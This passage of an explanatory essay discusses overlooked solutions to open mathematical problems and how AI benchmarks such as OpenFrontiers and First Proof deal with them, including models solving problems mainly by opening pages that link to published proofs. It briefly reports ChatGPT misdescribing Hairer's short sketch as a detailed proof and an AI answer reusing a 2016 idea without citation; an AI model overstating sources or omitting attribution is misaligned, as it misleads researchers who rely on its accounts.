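The Kourovka Notebook is a long-running collection of open problems in group theory, the study of symmetry. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, included its problem 11.9 in an early version of a test made up of research questions that were still open or first answered in 2026. They removed the problem after a review showed that its answer was already in the literature. The Notebook has two editors and is in its 21st edition, so answers can be overlooked even in an established collection, not just on a young website run by one person.

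One case among the early version's 90 problems is a rate of about 1%, close to that of the October search. But one case is too few to establish a rate, and the researchers had already tried to exclude questions with earlier answers. They also say their check for earlier work was not exhaustive.

Nobody has checked most lists of open problems even that thoroughly. Yao and colleagues also gathered 12,151 problem records from 62 collections, mostly in mathematics. They label 6,162 of them open only because the original sources do, and they warn that they have not verified that status. Another 5,591 have no current status.

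Their main experiment gives some evidence on the other side. They ran seven AI models, each in two ways, on 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026. The models had to produce a proof in Lean under three conditions, which made 560 attempts for each:

| What the model could consult | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 |
| Papers and web pages from before 6 January 2026 | 25 |
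| The live web | 181 |

In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with the live web, the model had opened a page that contained or linked to the published solution. No model solved Erdős problem #152 without the live web. With it, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the model opened the problem's page on Bloom's site or its discussion thread, which links to a proof. Models are therefore good at using a solution once a page connects it to the question, but lost solutions lack that connection.

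Access to the older literature gave the models no visible advantage. It should have helped if many of the 40 problems had forgotten solutions, so this is evidence that lost answers are uncommon among the questions mathematicians consider important. The evidence is weak because Yao and colleagues had tried to exclude problems with earlier solutions, and because a model that found an old proof might still have failed to write it in Lean.

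Two cases from current research came out of First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians set for AI systems in February 2026 (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They chose ten questions from their own work. They had solved each with a proof of about five pages or less, which they had not posted online. They first tried about 20 candidate questions on several models and rejected any for which this revealed an earlier answer they had not known about.

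Even so, a partial answer to one of the ten was already online. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, had asked about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields that comes from quantum field theory. He wanted to know whether adding the same smooth function to every field changes which events have probability zero. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that it does. Unless the added function is zero everywhere, some event has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other.

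Hairer had once posted a note with a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. According to Scientific American, he overlooked it when he chose the question, but the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had kept a copy. When the team tested the questions on 4 and 5 February, ChatGPT found the note and misdescribed it as a detailed proof. Hairer objects that the note was far too brief for that, and that mathematicians do not accept a result based on a rough sketch in an unpublished note. The case shows that an author can forget his own work, though a sketch like this is not a lost theorem as Pommerenke's and Hall's were.

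Tamara Kolda's question is better evidence that useful published ideas are hard to find. She had asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations that arises when analysing incomplete data. The best AI answer was correct and needed less computation than her own, because it used an idea that she had not seen but calls obvious in hindsight. Knowing that models often repeat existing work, she searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in a paper from 2016. She knew to try that phrase only because she had seen the solution. Her question came from active research in her own field, so Sutherland's explanation for the Erdős problems does not fit it well.

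The AI answer did not cite the earlier paper, and Kolda plans to use parts of the solution with better attribution. The organizers made the next round more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test of four AI systems, run under the organizers' control. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty referees assessed the 39 submissions for novelty and accurate citations as well as correct proofs.
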